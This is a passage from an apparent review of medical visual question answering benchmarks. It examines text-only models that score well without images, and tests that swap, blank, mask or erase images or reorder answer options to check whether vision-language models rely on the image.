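On held-out questions, this model beat every frontier VLM in the comparison, including some about a hundred times its size, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The paper shows the scores only in a chart, but other published figures suggest lower bounds for the model's score. The three radiology residents in Pal and colleagues' reader study averaged 70.9%, so if the lead is in percentage points, the text-only model scored above 80.9%. Asadi and colleagues also say that it ranked first on the benchmark, which would require a score above the 83.24% that MedGemma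 achieved on the private test set. Random guessing would get 25%.

The experiment does not identify the patterns the model learned. Some may be facts about patients, such as that most findings are absent from most X-rays. An unusual condition is therefore a fairly safe answer when a question asks what is absent. Phi-3.5, a small general-purpose VLM, scored 79.5% on questions about absence and only 36.4% on questions about presence, which would fit such a rule.

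Other patterns may come from GPT-4o. When Pal and colleagues had experts review 120 early questions, 10.8% had more than one valid answer, most often among questions about absence. The answer key records only one valid answer, and a model trained on 100,000 such questions could learn which one GPT-4o tends to record. After the team revised its instructions to GPT-4o, it found only two errors in a later set of 300 questions, so ambiguous questions can explain only a small part of the score.

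ReXVQA also asks models to explain their answers. Asadi and colleagues judged the text-only model's explanations comparable to the reference explanations, and sometimes indistinguishable from them. A fluent description of an X-ray is therefore no better evidence that a model looked at the image than its multiple-choice answer is.

### The comparison with radiologists

The human scores appear to come from Pal and colleagues' study, in which residents with access to the X-rays scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27% on 200 cases. These percentages correspond to 130, 138 and 153 correct answers out of 198, so two cases seem to be missing. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about six points either way, and averaging the three readers doesn't shrink it much because they all answered the same questions. The text-only model was scored on the much larger test sets of about 41,000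 questions each.

The residents also hadn't practiced on 100,000 questions by the same author. Such practice might have raised their scores too, without making them better at reading X-rays.

The answer key contains what GPT-4o extracted from the original radiologist's report. If a resident answers based on something visible on the X-ray that the report doesn't mention, the answer is marked wrong. The residents agreed strongly with one another, so some of their shared mistakes may be disagreements with the report. A text-only model trained on the key doesn't see the X-ray, so it can't lose points this way.

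A model can beat the residents' average on this benchmark without any ability to interpret X-rays. This weakens Pal and colleagues' claim that MedGemma, which answered 13 more questions correctly than the best resident, had overtaken experts. The result does not show that residents read X-rays badly.

### Guessing from the options

Wang and colleagues trained two text-only models, which they call guessers, for their work on MedQA-MM. The options-only guesser is based on Qwen3.5-4B. It gets the name of the dataset and a list of computed facts about the options, but not the question or the image. These facts include the length of each option, the difference in length between the two longest, and whether an option contains numbers, abbreviations, or words such as "always" or "none". The question-plus-options guesser is based on the larger Qwen3.5-9B and gets the question text and the same facts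 about the options.

The team trained the options-only guesser first on about 470,000 records from sources such as PMC-VQA and two collections of medical exam questions, then on about 3,900 questions from the six datasets under study, each in four prompt formats. It trained the question-plus-options guesser on 71,347 records.

The test used 3,743 other questions from the six datasets. The team kept test questions out of the training data by comparing question identifiers and normalized text, which catches exact copies but could miss reworded ones. Each guesser's answer is the option letter it gives the highest probability, so refusals can't lower its score.

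| Dataset | Chance rate | Options-only guesser | Question-plus-options guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS image questions | 17.24% | 32.96% | 87.78% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 24.95% | 51.66% | 70.16% |
| MedThinkVQA | 20.00% | 57.78% | 54.72% |
| NEJM Image Challenge | 20.00% | 34.49% | 56.12% |
| MMMU, health and medicine | 25.95% | 33.93% | 47.67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20.00% | 26.46% | 34.36% |
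| All | 22.13% | 38.12% | 53.75% |

The options-only guesser scored 57.78% on MedThinkVQA, a set of radiology teaching cases. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 54.9% and 57.2% on the 720 test cases for the best models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which had the patient's history and all the images. The guesser did as well with neither, although its score covers only 360 of the cases and it had trained on questions from the same source.

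Yao and colleagues had tried to prevent this by removing 137 cases whose history revealed the diagnosis and dropping questions that text-only models could solve. They also took the wrong options from the experts' lists of alternative diagnoses, so that every option would be plausible.

Plausible options can still contain cues. In one case, the correct diagnosis is that all the organs are mirror-reversed, with the heart on the right. The wrong options include a heart on the right without the other organs reversed, a syndrome that often involves the full reversal, and an imaging error that can make the heart look misplaced. Doctors list alternatives because they resemble the true diagnosis, so the correct option may be the one that has the most in common with the others. A model guessing without the image could learn to look for that option, though the scores don't show whether this one did.

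Length is an easier cue to confirm. Wang and colleagues found that the correct option is longer than every other option in 38.5% of MedThinkVQA's questions, against the 20% expected if length were irrelevant. Always choosing the longest option would therefore score close to 40%, so the guesser must have used other cues as well to reach 57.78%.

Adding the question text did not help on MedThinkVQA. The question-plus-options guesser got 197 of the 360 cases right and the options-only guesser got 208, a gap that could be due to chance. The two guessers also differ in size and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of the question. On the AMBOSS questions, the question text seems nearly enough to answer from, since adding it raises the score from 32.96% to 87.78%. Qwen3.5-9B could also have seen some of the AMBOSS material before.

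Knowing the dataset's name lets a guesser apply different rules to different datasets, such as preferring long options only where that works. A VLM in an ordinary test gets the name only if the prompt includes it, and has to work out the option lengths itself. So Wang and colleagues describe the guessers as stress tests and don't rank them against other models.

Training added little to the question-plus-options score. Without it, Qwen3.5-9B scored 50.7% on the full set of 7,706 questions when given the question and options, only three points below the guesser's score on its test questions. The model evidently already had most of the knowledge it uses to answer from the text, including ordinary medical knowledge. On MedXpertQA-MM, the guesser scored 34.36%, well below the 49.2% that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored without images or special training, so small guessers can miss much of what a larger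 model can infer.

### Pathology slides and the untrained backbone

Comparing a model with the same model before training can measure what it learned. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with SlideChat, a VLM that answers questions about whole pathology slides. Its developers built it on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it on questions and answers about slides. Unlike the guessers, SlideChat was trained with images.

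The test used 1,227 multiple-choice questions from SlideBench-VQA, a benchmark made from a public collection of cancer cases called TCGA.

| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SlideChat | Question, options and slide | 74.82% |
| SlideChat | Question and options | 74.41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Question and options | 43.52% |
| Always the most common answer letter | None | 40.7% |

Without the slide, SlideChat lost five correct answers out of more than 900. Giving it a slide from a different case did not change its score significantly either, even on questions about a cancer's grade and stage, which a pathologist would need the slide to answer. WSI-LLaVA, another slide model, scored a few points lower in these tests, a statistically significant drop.

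The backbone without slide training barely did better than always choosing the most common answer letter, so it could not have known the answers from general medical knowledge. Without seeing a slide, SlideChat scored about 31 points higher than the backbone, so it must have learned to answer these questions from their text during its training on slides. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to regularities in the training data. Some of it could also come from memorizing particular questions, since benchmarks made from TCGA typically draw on the same cases as the data used to train these models.

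The answer options mattered more to SlideChat than the slide did. Reordering the options lowered its accuracy significantly. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", its accuracy fell below 40.7%, so it usually chose one of the wrong options. We would expect this from a model that has learned which answers tend to be correct and doesn't check them against the tissue. The tests cover only multiple-choice questions, so SlideChat could depend more on the slide when it writes free text.

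### Surgical video

*Advancing surgical VQA with scene graph knowledge* (Yuan, Kattel and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison for questions about frames from surgical videos. The researchers trained language-only and multimodal models on three datasets. The table shows ClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text, and a version of VisualBERT, which also gets the image.

| Dataset | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, with images | F-score, text only | F-score, with images |
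|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoVis-18-VQA | 60.4% | 63.2% | 40.8% | 33.6% |
| Cholec80-VQA | 83.1% | 89.8% | 24.4% | 63.4% |
| SSG-VQA | 52.3% | 58.7% | 49.9% | 57.7% |

On EndoVis-18-VQA, the language-only model had a higher F-score than the multimodal model and higher recall (50.7% against 39.6%), but slightly lower accuracy. The F-score and recall seem to weight rare and common answers equally, so the multimodal model was probably better at common answers and worse at rare ones. A multimodal model could match the language-only one by ignoring the images, so its lower F-score also suggests that it learned poorly from its training data.

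EndoVis-18-VQA has about 11,000 questions, but only 17 are distinct, so a text-only model can do little more than learn the most common answers to each. It still scores 60.4%, which shows how unevenly the answers are distributed.

Results on Cholec80-VQA show why accuracy alone is not enough. The text-only model reaches 83.1% accuracy, but its F-score is less than half that of the multimodal model. Most of its correct answers are probably common ones, and it fails on the rare answers that require the image.

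Yuan and colleagues built SSG-VQA to be harder to answer without images. They generated its questions from lists of the objects in each frame and the relations between them, and left out questions such as "How many livers are visible?", to which the answer is always "one". The text-only model still got 52.3%, only 6.4 points less than the model with images.

### What the guessers say about other models

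A trained text-only model shows what a VLM could exploit in the text, but a VLM may get the same score in a different way. MedGemma's 83.24% on ReXVQA might come from reading the X-rays, from cues in the text, or from both, and the text-only model's similar score doesn't show which. A VLM may also be unable to use the patterns that a text-only model learned from 100,000 of GPT-4o's questions if it has never seen any of them.

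Models trained without images are a more relevant comparison for VLMs that were trained on a benchmark's own training questions, because those VLMs could have learned the same patterns. Training a text-only copy on the same questions would be a natural control for gains such as Qwen3-VL-4B's 17.6 points on OmniMedVQA. If the copy improved nearly as much, the gain would be poor evidence that the VLM had become better at reading images, although it might have.

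Habits learned from text can persist even when a model gets an image. In an example from Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a model trained on text alone gets a chest X-ray and is asked whether the liver is normal. It notes the mismatch in its reasoning but still concludes that the liver looks normal.

Other models respond to the image, even on questions where a text-only model does well. In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, MedGemma-27B-text, which had no special training on their questions, beat two vision-language models (VLMs) on the pooled set. But when the researchers replaced the X-rays with other patients' X-rays, three other VLMs changed their answers in line with the new images.

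## What happens when the image is swapped, blanked or masked

A model that scores well without the images may still use them when it has them. To find out, researchers change the image and ask the same question. If a model correctly says that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, it should say there is no collapsed lung when given an X-ray of healthy lungs. If it doesn't, its first answer may not have come from the image.

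An image swap is also closer to normal use. The model still gets a chest X-ray with a question about a chest X-ray, so it should be less likely to refuse or give a default answer.

### Swapping chest X-rays

Lotfinia and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind, with 2,548 yes/no questions about the X-rays of 1,608 patients. In 1,852 of the questions, the model is asked whether a finding is present. These are the 1,400 questions in the roughly balanced part and another 452 about findings that a radiologist had marked with a box. The other 696 ask whether a sentence from a radiology report describes the X-ray, and 576 of those sentences contain a planted error.

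The team tested five VLMs, two language models that got only the question, and RAD-DINO. RAD-DINO is an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding, and it is not given the question's wording.

For every question about a finding, the researchers replaced the X-ray with two others from different patients. One had the same label for that finding and the other had the opposite label. They then looked at the questions that the system had originally answered correctly and calculated three figures:

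- The share kept is the percentage of correct answers that stay the same after the same-label swap.
- The share flipped is the percentage of correct answers that change after the opposite-label swap.
- The swap premium is the share flipped minus the percentage of answers that changed after the same-label swap, or flipped − (100 − kept).

Suppose a system correctly answers "yes" to "Is pneumothorax present in this chest X-ray?" for a patient with a collapsed lung. A same-label swap replaces the image with one from another patient with a collapsed lung, so "yes" is still right. An opposite-label swap uses an image from a patient without one, so the right answer becomes "no". Over all such questions, Gemma-4-26B changed 22.3% of its correct answers after same-label swaps and 53.6% after opposite-label swaps. Its premium is the difference, about 31 points.

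A model that read every image perfectly would have a premium of 100. A model that ignores the image never changes its answer, so its premium is 0. A model that answers by coin toss changes about half its answers after either swap, so its premium is also 0. Judged only by the share of answers it flips, the coin-tossing model would seem to use the image, so the premium needs both swaps.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Kept, same label | Flipped, opposite label | Swap premium |
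|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2% (findings only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

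The researchers sorted the systems into three groups using a rule fixed before the opposite-label swap. The top four systems in the table count as using the image because their premiums are clearly above zero. The two text-only models ignore the image by design. LLaVA-Med-7B is grouped with them because it received every X-ray and answered "yes" to all of them. Mistral-Small-4-119B is "unstable" because it changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed.

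Even the four systems that use the image kept roughly half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong. The share depended heavily on the finding. The systems flipped between 67% and 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), but three of the four flipped less than 6% of those about atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung). A model described as using the image may therefore hardly use it for some findings.

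The same rule put each system in the same group as before on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from a different hospital. But the replacement X-rays match the originals only on the label for one finding, so a model could pass the swap test for a collapsed lung by detecting a chest tube instead of the collapse. The researchers checked one other possible difference between the X-rays, the direction from which they were taken. When they kept only the 680 questions whose three X-rays were taken from the same direction, the four systems' premiums fell to between 16 and 34, and no system changed groups.

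In 2025, Gu and colleagues tried a smaller swap with 40 NEJM Image Challenge questions. They replaced each image with one that fits a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to learned pairings of images and answers. However, a model that ignored the image would have kept choosing the old answer and scored close to zero, whereas GPT-5 followed the new image about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read than the originals.

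### Accuracy where the image is needed

The table shows why Lotfinia and colleagues report image use separately from accuracy. MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% without seeing the X-rays, more than two VLMs that were given them. Always answering "no" would have scored 52.0%. The 55.3% leaves out questions the model declined to answer, including 251 report sentences for which it asked to see the image. Counting its missing answers as wrong lowers the score to 49.8%, still above the two VLMs but below always answering "no".

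The researchers then kept only the 1,976 questions whose answers depend on the X-ray. They removed the 452 questions with boxes, for which the answer is always "yes", and 120 report sentences whose only error is a typo or a similar-sounding word. On the remaining questions, Gemma-4-26B had a balanced accuracy of 63.4%, compared with 53.0% for the text-only MedGemma-27B-text. This 10.4-point lead was the largest for any VLM. Qwen3-VL-32B led by 7.7 points, and MedGemma-1.5-4B led by 4.6.

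These leads over the text-only model are small for models that receive the X-ray, and they come from the questions about findings. On the report sentences, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B had balanced accuracy within one point of the text-only model's, although most of the planted errors can be spotted only by looking at the X-ray.

The reader study gives an idea of how much information the systems missed. Two board-certified radiologists answered 200 of the questions, half about X-rays with the finding and half about X-rays without it. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%, each significantly below both radiologists. The radiologists had an advantage because they saw the X-rays at 512 × 512 pixels, while the systems saw them at 224 × 224.

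The systems that use the image found the abnormalities about as often as the radiologists did, but they more often reported ones that weren't there. They answered "yes" for 40 to 49 of the 100 X-rays without the finding, while the radiologists' scores imply 14 and 26.

The swap premium equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100 on the replacement X-rays, so it can be compared with these results. A reader who did as well on those X-rays as either radiologist did on the 200 cases would have a premium of about 72 or 64. The best VLM's premium was 31. The comparison is rough because the radiologists read different X-rays, but it suggests that the highest realistic premium is well below 100.

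On a second set of 80 X-rays, all of which showed the finding, the ranking reversed. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering "yes", and MedGemma-27B-text scored 83.8%, while three radiologists scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3%. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that VLMs got wrong. Still, the result shows that comparing models with doctors means little unless some of the X-rays lack the finding.

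### Masking and erasing the evidence

Swapping the image changes everything in it at once. To test whether an answer depends on the abnormality itself, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area inside the radiologist's box on the 452 X-rays that had one. This changed 33.5% of correct "yes" answers for MedGemma-1.5-4B, 29.8% for Gemma-4-26B and 17.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

A black rectangle might confuse a model wherever it is, so the researchers also covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually in the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. This changed about 10% to 15% of the three VLMs' correct answers. Covering the marked area had a larger effect, by 4 to 20 percentage points depending on the model.

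Masking can show that a marked area matters to a model, but a small effect is weak evidence that the model isn't using the image. RAD-DINO, which has only the image to go on, changed just 6.3% of its answers when the box was covered. When the two radiologists read the masked X-rays, one changed 38.4% of his or her correct answers and the other only 13.3%. There is often evidence outside the box, such as a displaced heart, and some boxes are poor. Two radiologists rated only 58 and 47 of a sample of 120 boxes as covering the main location of the finding.

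The models' confidence did not help distinguish the two kinds of answer. Qwen3-VL-32B was on average 93.5% confident in correct answers that stayed the same after masking and 82.3% confident in those that changed.

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) removed lesions without leaving a black rectangle, using software that fills a chosen area with plausible surrounding tissue. As a control, they filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. The test has 219 images with a lesion, including colonoscopy frames, brain MRI scans, breast ultrasound images and chest X-rays, and 288 images without one. Nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered a yes/no question about each image, such as whether there is a polyp.

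| What the model saw | How often it reported the finding (range over nine models) |
|---|---|
| Lesion visible (original or control edit) | 82.9–88.8% |
| Lesion erased | 41.1–61.6% |
| Different image that never had a lesion | 9.0–30.9% |
| Uniform gray image | 0% |

The models performed nearly equally on images with a lesion, but the share of erased lesions they still reported differed by 20 points between Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest.

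Some of these reports may have been right, because the software didn't always remove the lesion completely. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist read 36 of the erased images without knowing which images had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. The models reported the finding 64.6% of the time on those 16 images and 43.3% of the time on the other 20, which the specialists accepted as free of the finding. Incomplete erasure explains only part of the effect. Another part comes from general questions such as "Is there an abnormality?", for which "yes" is correct if the image shows a second problem. But on questions that name the finding, the models still reported between 37.7% and 53.5% of the erased lesions.

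All nine models asked for a better image when shown a gray one, which is why the last row shows zero. If they had answered from the question alone, they would have reported lesions in gray images too. Something in the erased pictures led them to say "yes", perhaps the surrounding tissue, a surgical instrument or a trace of the lesion. However, the instructions listed asking for a better image as a possible reply, whereas Asadi and colleagues left the images out without telling the models, so the gray-image result doesn't contradict their finding that models describe images they never received.

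### Reinforcement learning and image sensitivity

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) used swapped and blank images to test whether training makes a model depend less on images. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM. One had no medical training. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on about 23,000 text-only medical questions and the other on PMC-VQA questions with images.

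Each version answered 100 questions from each of PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. It answered them with the right image, with a plain gray one and with an image from another question in the same benchmark. The researchers define four measures:

- The visual reliance score is accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the wrong one.
- The blank drop is accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the gray one.
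- Image sensitivity is the share of questions for which the answer changes when the wrong image replaces the right one, whether or not either answer is correct.
- The rate of ungrounded visual claims is the share of questions for which the model's written reasoning describes something in the image that the question didn't mention, yet its answer stays the same with the wrong image.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Visual reliance score | Blank drop | Image sensitivity | Ungrounded visual claims |
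|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 13.0 points | 48.2% | 38% |
| Trained without images | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 11.5 points | 50.0% | 40% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 12.5 points | 39.8% | 43% |

Training with images raised accuracy by 2.3 points, while image sensitivity fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning improves accuracy but makes answers depend less on the image. A follow-up by Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, reports that the accuracy gain is not statistically significant.

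Image sensitivity is also hard to interpret because the correct answer may be the same for the wrong image. If 20% of X-rays show a certain finding, two X-rays picked at random have different correct answers only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a perfect reader would have an image sensitivity of 32% on that question. The researchers say that the 60.2% of answers that stayed the same were given without using the image at all, but some of them may be correct readings of both images. Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this problem by separating same-label swaps from opposite-label swaps.

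On VQA-RAD, training with images raised the visual reliance score from 9 to 17 points but lowered image sensitivity from 43% to 29%. If all 100 questions were yes/no, every changed answer would turn a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, so we can work out the number of each. Of the 43 answers the untrained version changed, 26 would have been right with the correct image and 17 wrong. Of the 29 the trained version changed, 23 would have been right and 6 wrong. The drop in sensitivity would then be mostly a drop in cases where the correct image had misled the model, from 17 to 6, so most of it would not be a loss.

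The PMC-VQA results are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Training on that benchmark raised the model's score from 50% to 57% with the right image, from 29% to 48% with the gray image, and from 25%, the chance rate, to 44% with the wrong image. The gain was 7 points with the right image and 19 points with each of the others, as we would expect if the model had learned which answers tend to be correct in PMC-VQA. Each score covers only 100 questions, but gains of 19 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

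On PathVQA, the version trained without images was 65% accurate with the wrong images and 56% accurate with the right ones, giving it a negative visual reliance score. The margin of error runs from 21 points worse with the right image to 5 points better, so the difference may well be noise.

The two papers also describe the wrong image differently, though they report the same accuracies. *Beyond Accuracy* says that the image came from another question, while the follow-up says that it was the original image cut into small squares and rearranged. The example in *Beyond Accuracy*, a chest X-ray in place of an abdominal CT scan, fits its own description. A scrambled image keeps the colors and textures of the original, so it would be a weaker test of whether a model notices the wrong patient.

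In the follow-up, the team also replaced images with similar-looking ones that had a different correct answer. This lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Part of this gap may come from how the team chose the replacements. In its training data, each replacement was an image whose own question had a different answer. If the test used the same method, the original answer could still be right for the new image. For example, one scan's question may be whether the liver is visible ("yes"), and another's whether there is a fracture ("no"). If both scans show a liver, "yes" is still the correct answer to the first question after the swap.

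### Blank images and wrong images

Models respond differently to a missing image, a blank one and a picture of noise, though researchers often treat these as interchangeable ways of removing visual information. In the follow-up by Zafar and colleagues, the untrained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.5% with a gray image and 34.5% with no image. The version trained with images scored higher with no image (54.8%) than with a gray one (46.3%), and came close to the 58.8% it scored with the right image.

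Lotfinia and colleagues found similar differences when they replaced every X-ray with the same noise image or the same photograph of a cat. With either image, the only answer the three VLMs that use the image gave to questions about findings was "no", so they kept only their correct "no" answers, which were between 25% and 41% of all their correct answers. Gemma-4-26B responded 1,562 times that it could not answer because the cat photograph showed no chest. Yet with no image, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers. RAD-DINO, which had the highest swap premium, answered "yes" to 84% of the questions with the cat and kept about 64% of its correct answers, so by that measure it would seem to barely need the X-ray. The share of correct answers a system keeps without the X-ray depends on its default answer and on how often that answer is correct in the benchmark.

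Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, show that models that often change their verdict when the image is blank don't necessarily do so when the image is wrong. They tested VLMs as judges, which grade another model's reasoning about an image, and used charts, optical illusions, mathematical figures and maps instead of medical images. Four commercial judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank, but in only 57% when it came from a different item. Four open-weight judges changed theirs more often for wrong images (41%) than for blank ones (24%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap, at 90% for blank images and 33% for wrong ones.

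A medical model that behaved as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did would seem to rely heavily on images in a blank-image test, but it might often give the same answer if the scan were swapped for another patient's.

The study also found that a judge can fail to react to a changed image even though it can read the original. The researchers planted a false statement in the reasoning, then edited the image to make the statement true. On 22 questions about maps, Llama-3.2-Vision never changed its verdict after the edit. But with the original image, it preferred the correct reasoning to the false version every time. It could evidently read the original maps, so its failure to react to the edits doesn't mean it ignored the images. Similarly, the models in Lotfinia and colleagues' atelectasis swaps may have looked at the X-rays but been unable to see the difference, particularly at 224 × 224 pixels.

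Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, compared the image conditions by giving seven small VLMs the yes/no questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med 2019.

| Image | Accuracy | Answered "yes" | Same answer as with the right image | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right image | 76.2% | 48.7% | 100% | 87.1% |
| No image | 54.4% | 49.6% | 60.4% | 79.0% |
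| Black image | 54.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% | 79.4% |
| Random image from the same benchmark | 56.0% | 29.4% | 61.9% | 90.1% |

Without images, the seven small VLMs kept 71% of their accuracy, within the 70–80% range that Asadi and colleagues report for much larger models. But they kept only about 17% of their above-chance accuracy without an image and about 23% with a random one. Both tests suggest that small VLMs get most of their above-chance accuracy on these benchmarks from the image.

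The agreement figures also need adjusting for chance. Two unrelated sets of answers with these shares of "yes" would match about half the time, so a match of around 60% is only about 10 points above chance.

The models were more confident with a random image than with the right one. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that the models don't notice the mismatch, but the higher confidence may also be partly reasonable. If the question asks about a liver lesion and the random image is a head scan, a confident "no" is defensible, and the models did say "no" much more often with random images.

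Wu and colleagues also used sensitivity to the image to predict which answers were wrong. They measured how each answer's probability changed when they removed, blackened or blurred the image or added noise to it, and fitted a simple statistical model to these changes. It had an AUROC of 73.6% for telling wrong answers from right ones, against 55.5% for a method that asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers vary. Repeating a question doesn't expose an error caused by its wording, because the model answering it makes the same mistake each time.

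## What happens when the options or the wording are changed

Researchers can keep the image and change the text without changing the correct answer. They reorder the options, edit an option that stands out, or reword the question. A model that answers from the medical content should choose the same answer as before.

### Uneven answer keys and favorite letters

The order of the options can matter because correct answers may cluster at one position, as they do at B in PMC-VQA, or because a model may favor a position or letter, whatever the question. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and chooses A for the rest. If A is correct for a quarter of the remaining questions, the model scores 60% + 40% × 0.25 = 70%. If A is correct for 40% of them, it scores 76%.

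Randomly shuffling the options spreads the correct answers evenly over the positions. On the uneven benchmark, the model's score falls from 76% to 70%, which shows that the correct answers were clustered. On the even benchmark, its score stays at 70%, although its preference for A is just as strong. We can detect the preference there by checking whether the model chose the same option, rather than the same letter, in both orders. A shuffle puts a different option first three times out of four, so the model changes its choice on 75% of the questions it can't answer, or 30% of all questions.

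An unchanged score after shuffling the options is weak evidence that a model ignores their position. Shuffling can't show whether the model relies on their wording, because the longest option is still the longest after it moves.

Shuffling the answer options showed that correct answers are unevenly distributed across positions in SpuriVerse, a benchmark of non-medical images. In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025), shuffling lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL from 43.37% to 37.50%, but Llama 3.2-Vision scored about the same before (39.60%) and after (39.76%). After supervised training, the Llama model scored 50.16% in the original order and 40.16% after shuffling. Nearly all of its gain from training depended on the order of the options, presumably because it had learned to favor positions that happened to match the answer key.

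If the first option is always labeled A, a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first option. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, separated the two by labeling the options A, B, C, D from top to bottom and then D, C, B, A. Their 63,894 questions ask which of four descriptions fits a photograph, such as one of a bird or a car, and the correct answers are spread evenly. When the wrong descriptions were very different from the right one, three models chose each letter about as often as it was correct. When the descriptions were very similar, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as it was correct, wherever A stood in the list, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed a mixture of letter and position preferences. Models seem to show these preferences mainly when they can't tell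 the options apart.

Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Candidate-Expanding Routing with Permutation-Stabilized Experts for Mixed-Format Medical VQA*, measured how much position bias lowers accuracy on medical images. They gave Qwen3.6-27B each of 1,403 questions several times, moving the options along one place each time until every option had been in every position. Then they averaged the model's scores for each option. If a score is the sum of the option's merit and a bonus for its position, averaging gives every option the same bonus, so position no longer affects the ranking. Accuracy rose from 58.95% to 63.36%, with an uncertainty range of 2.4 to 6.5 points for the gain.

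Averaging over positions does not remove cues in the content of the options. On the same questions, a simple program that was given only the options and looked up similar ones among 11,592 training questions scored 61.30%, higher than the untrained model scored with the images and the options in a single order.

### Conflicting results on option order

Most tests of option order on medical questions have involved no images. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, shuffled the options in six sets of exam and case questions. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) did the same for questions about individual diseases, and *To Generate or to Retrieve?* (2024) did so for two older medical models. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested option order with MedGemma-4B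 on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, gave GPT-4o-mini 200 questions from each of several medical benchmarks and reordered the options once per question.

Two studies reordered the answer options in questions that came with images. Gu and colleagues used 175 questions from the NEJM Image Challenge that clinicians agreed require the image. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used non-medical Vietnamese exam questions.

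| Study | Model | Images | Change in accuracy after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | No | +0.3 points |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | No | +0.6 points |
| *Repair Before Reinforce* | Several | No | Less than 1 point on average |
| *To Generate or to Retrieve?* | Two older medical models | No | Up to 4.4 and 5.9 points |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B | No | Down by up to 27.4 points |
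| Xu, Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | No | Down by 27 to 45 points |
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Removed | −5.7 points |
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Yes | +4.6 points |
| Dang and colleagues | Several VLMs | Yes | −0.3 points |

The very large losses all come from tests without images. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) also found only minor changes when it shuffled the options for Qwen3.5-9B, a recent VLM, on non-medical images. An image may make a model less sensitive to such changes by giving it other information to use, but the models and questions differ too much between these studies to show that.

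The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Average accuracy can stay stable while many answers change, as with the model that prefers A. Sadanandan and Behzadan counted these changes and found that MedGemma gave a different answer 59.1% of the time on average when the options moved. Model strength explains less of the conflict than one might expect. Qwen2.5-7B scored only about 47% in Yang and colleagues' tests, so it was often unsure, yet its accuracy hardly changed.

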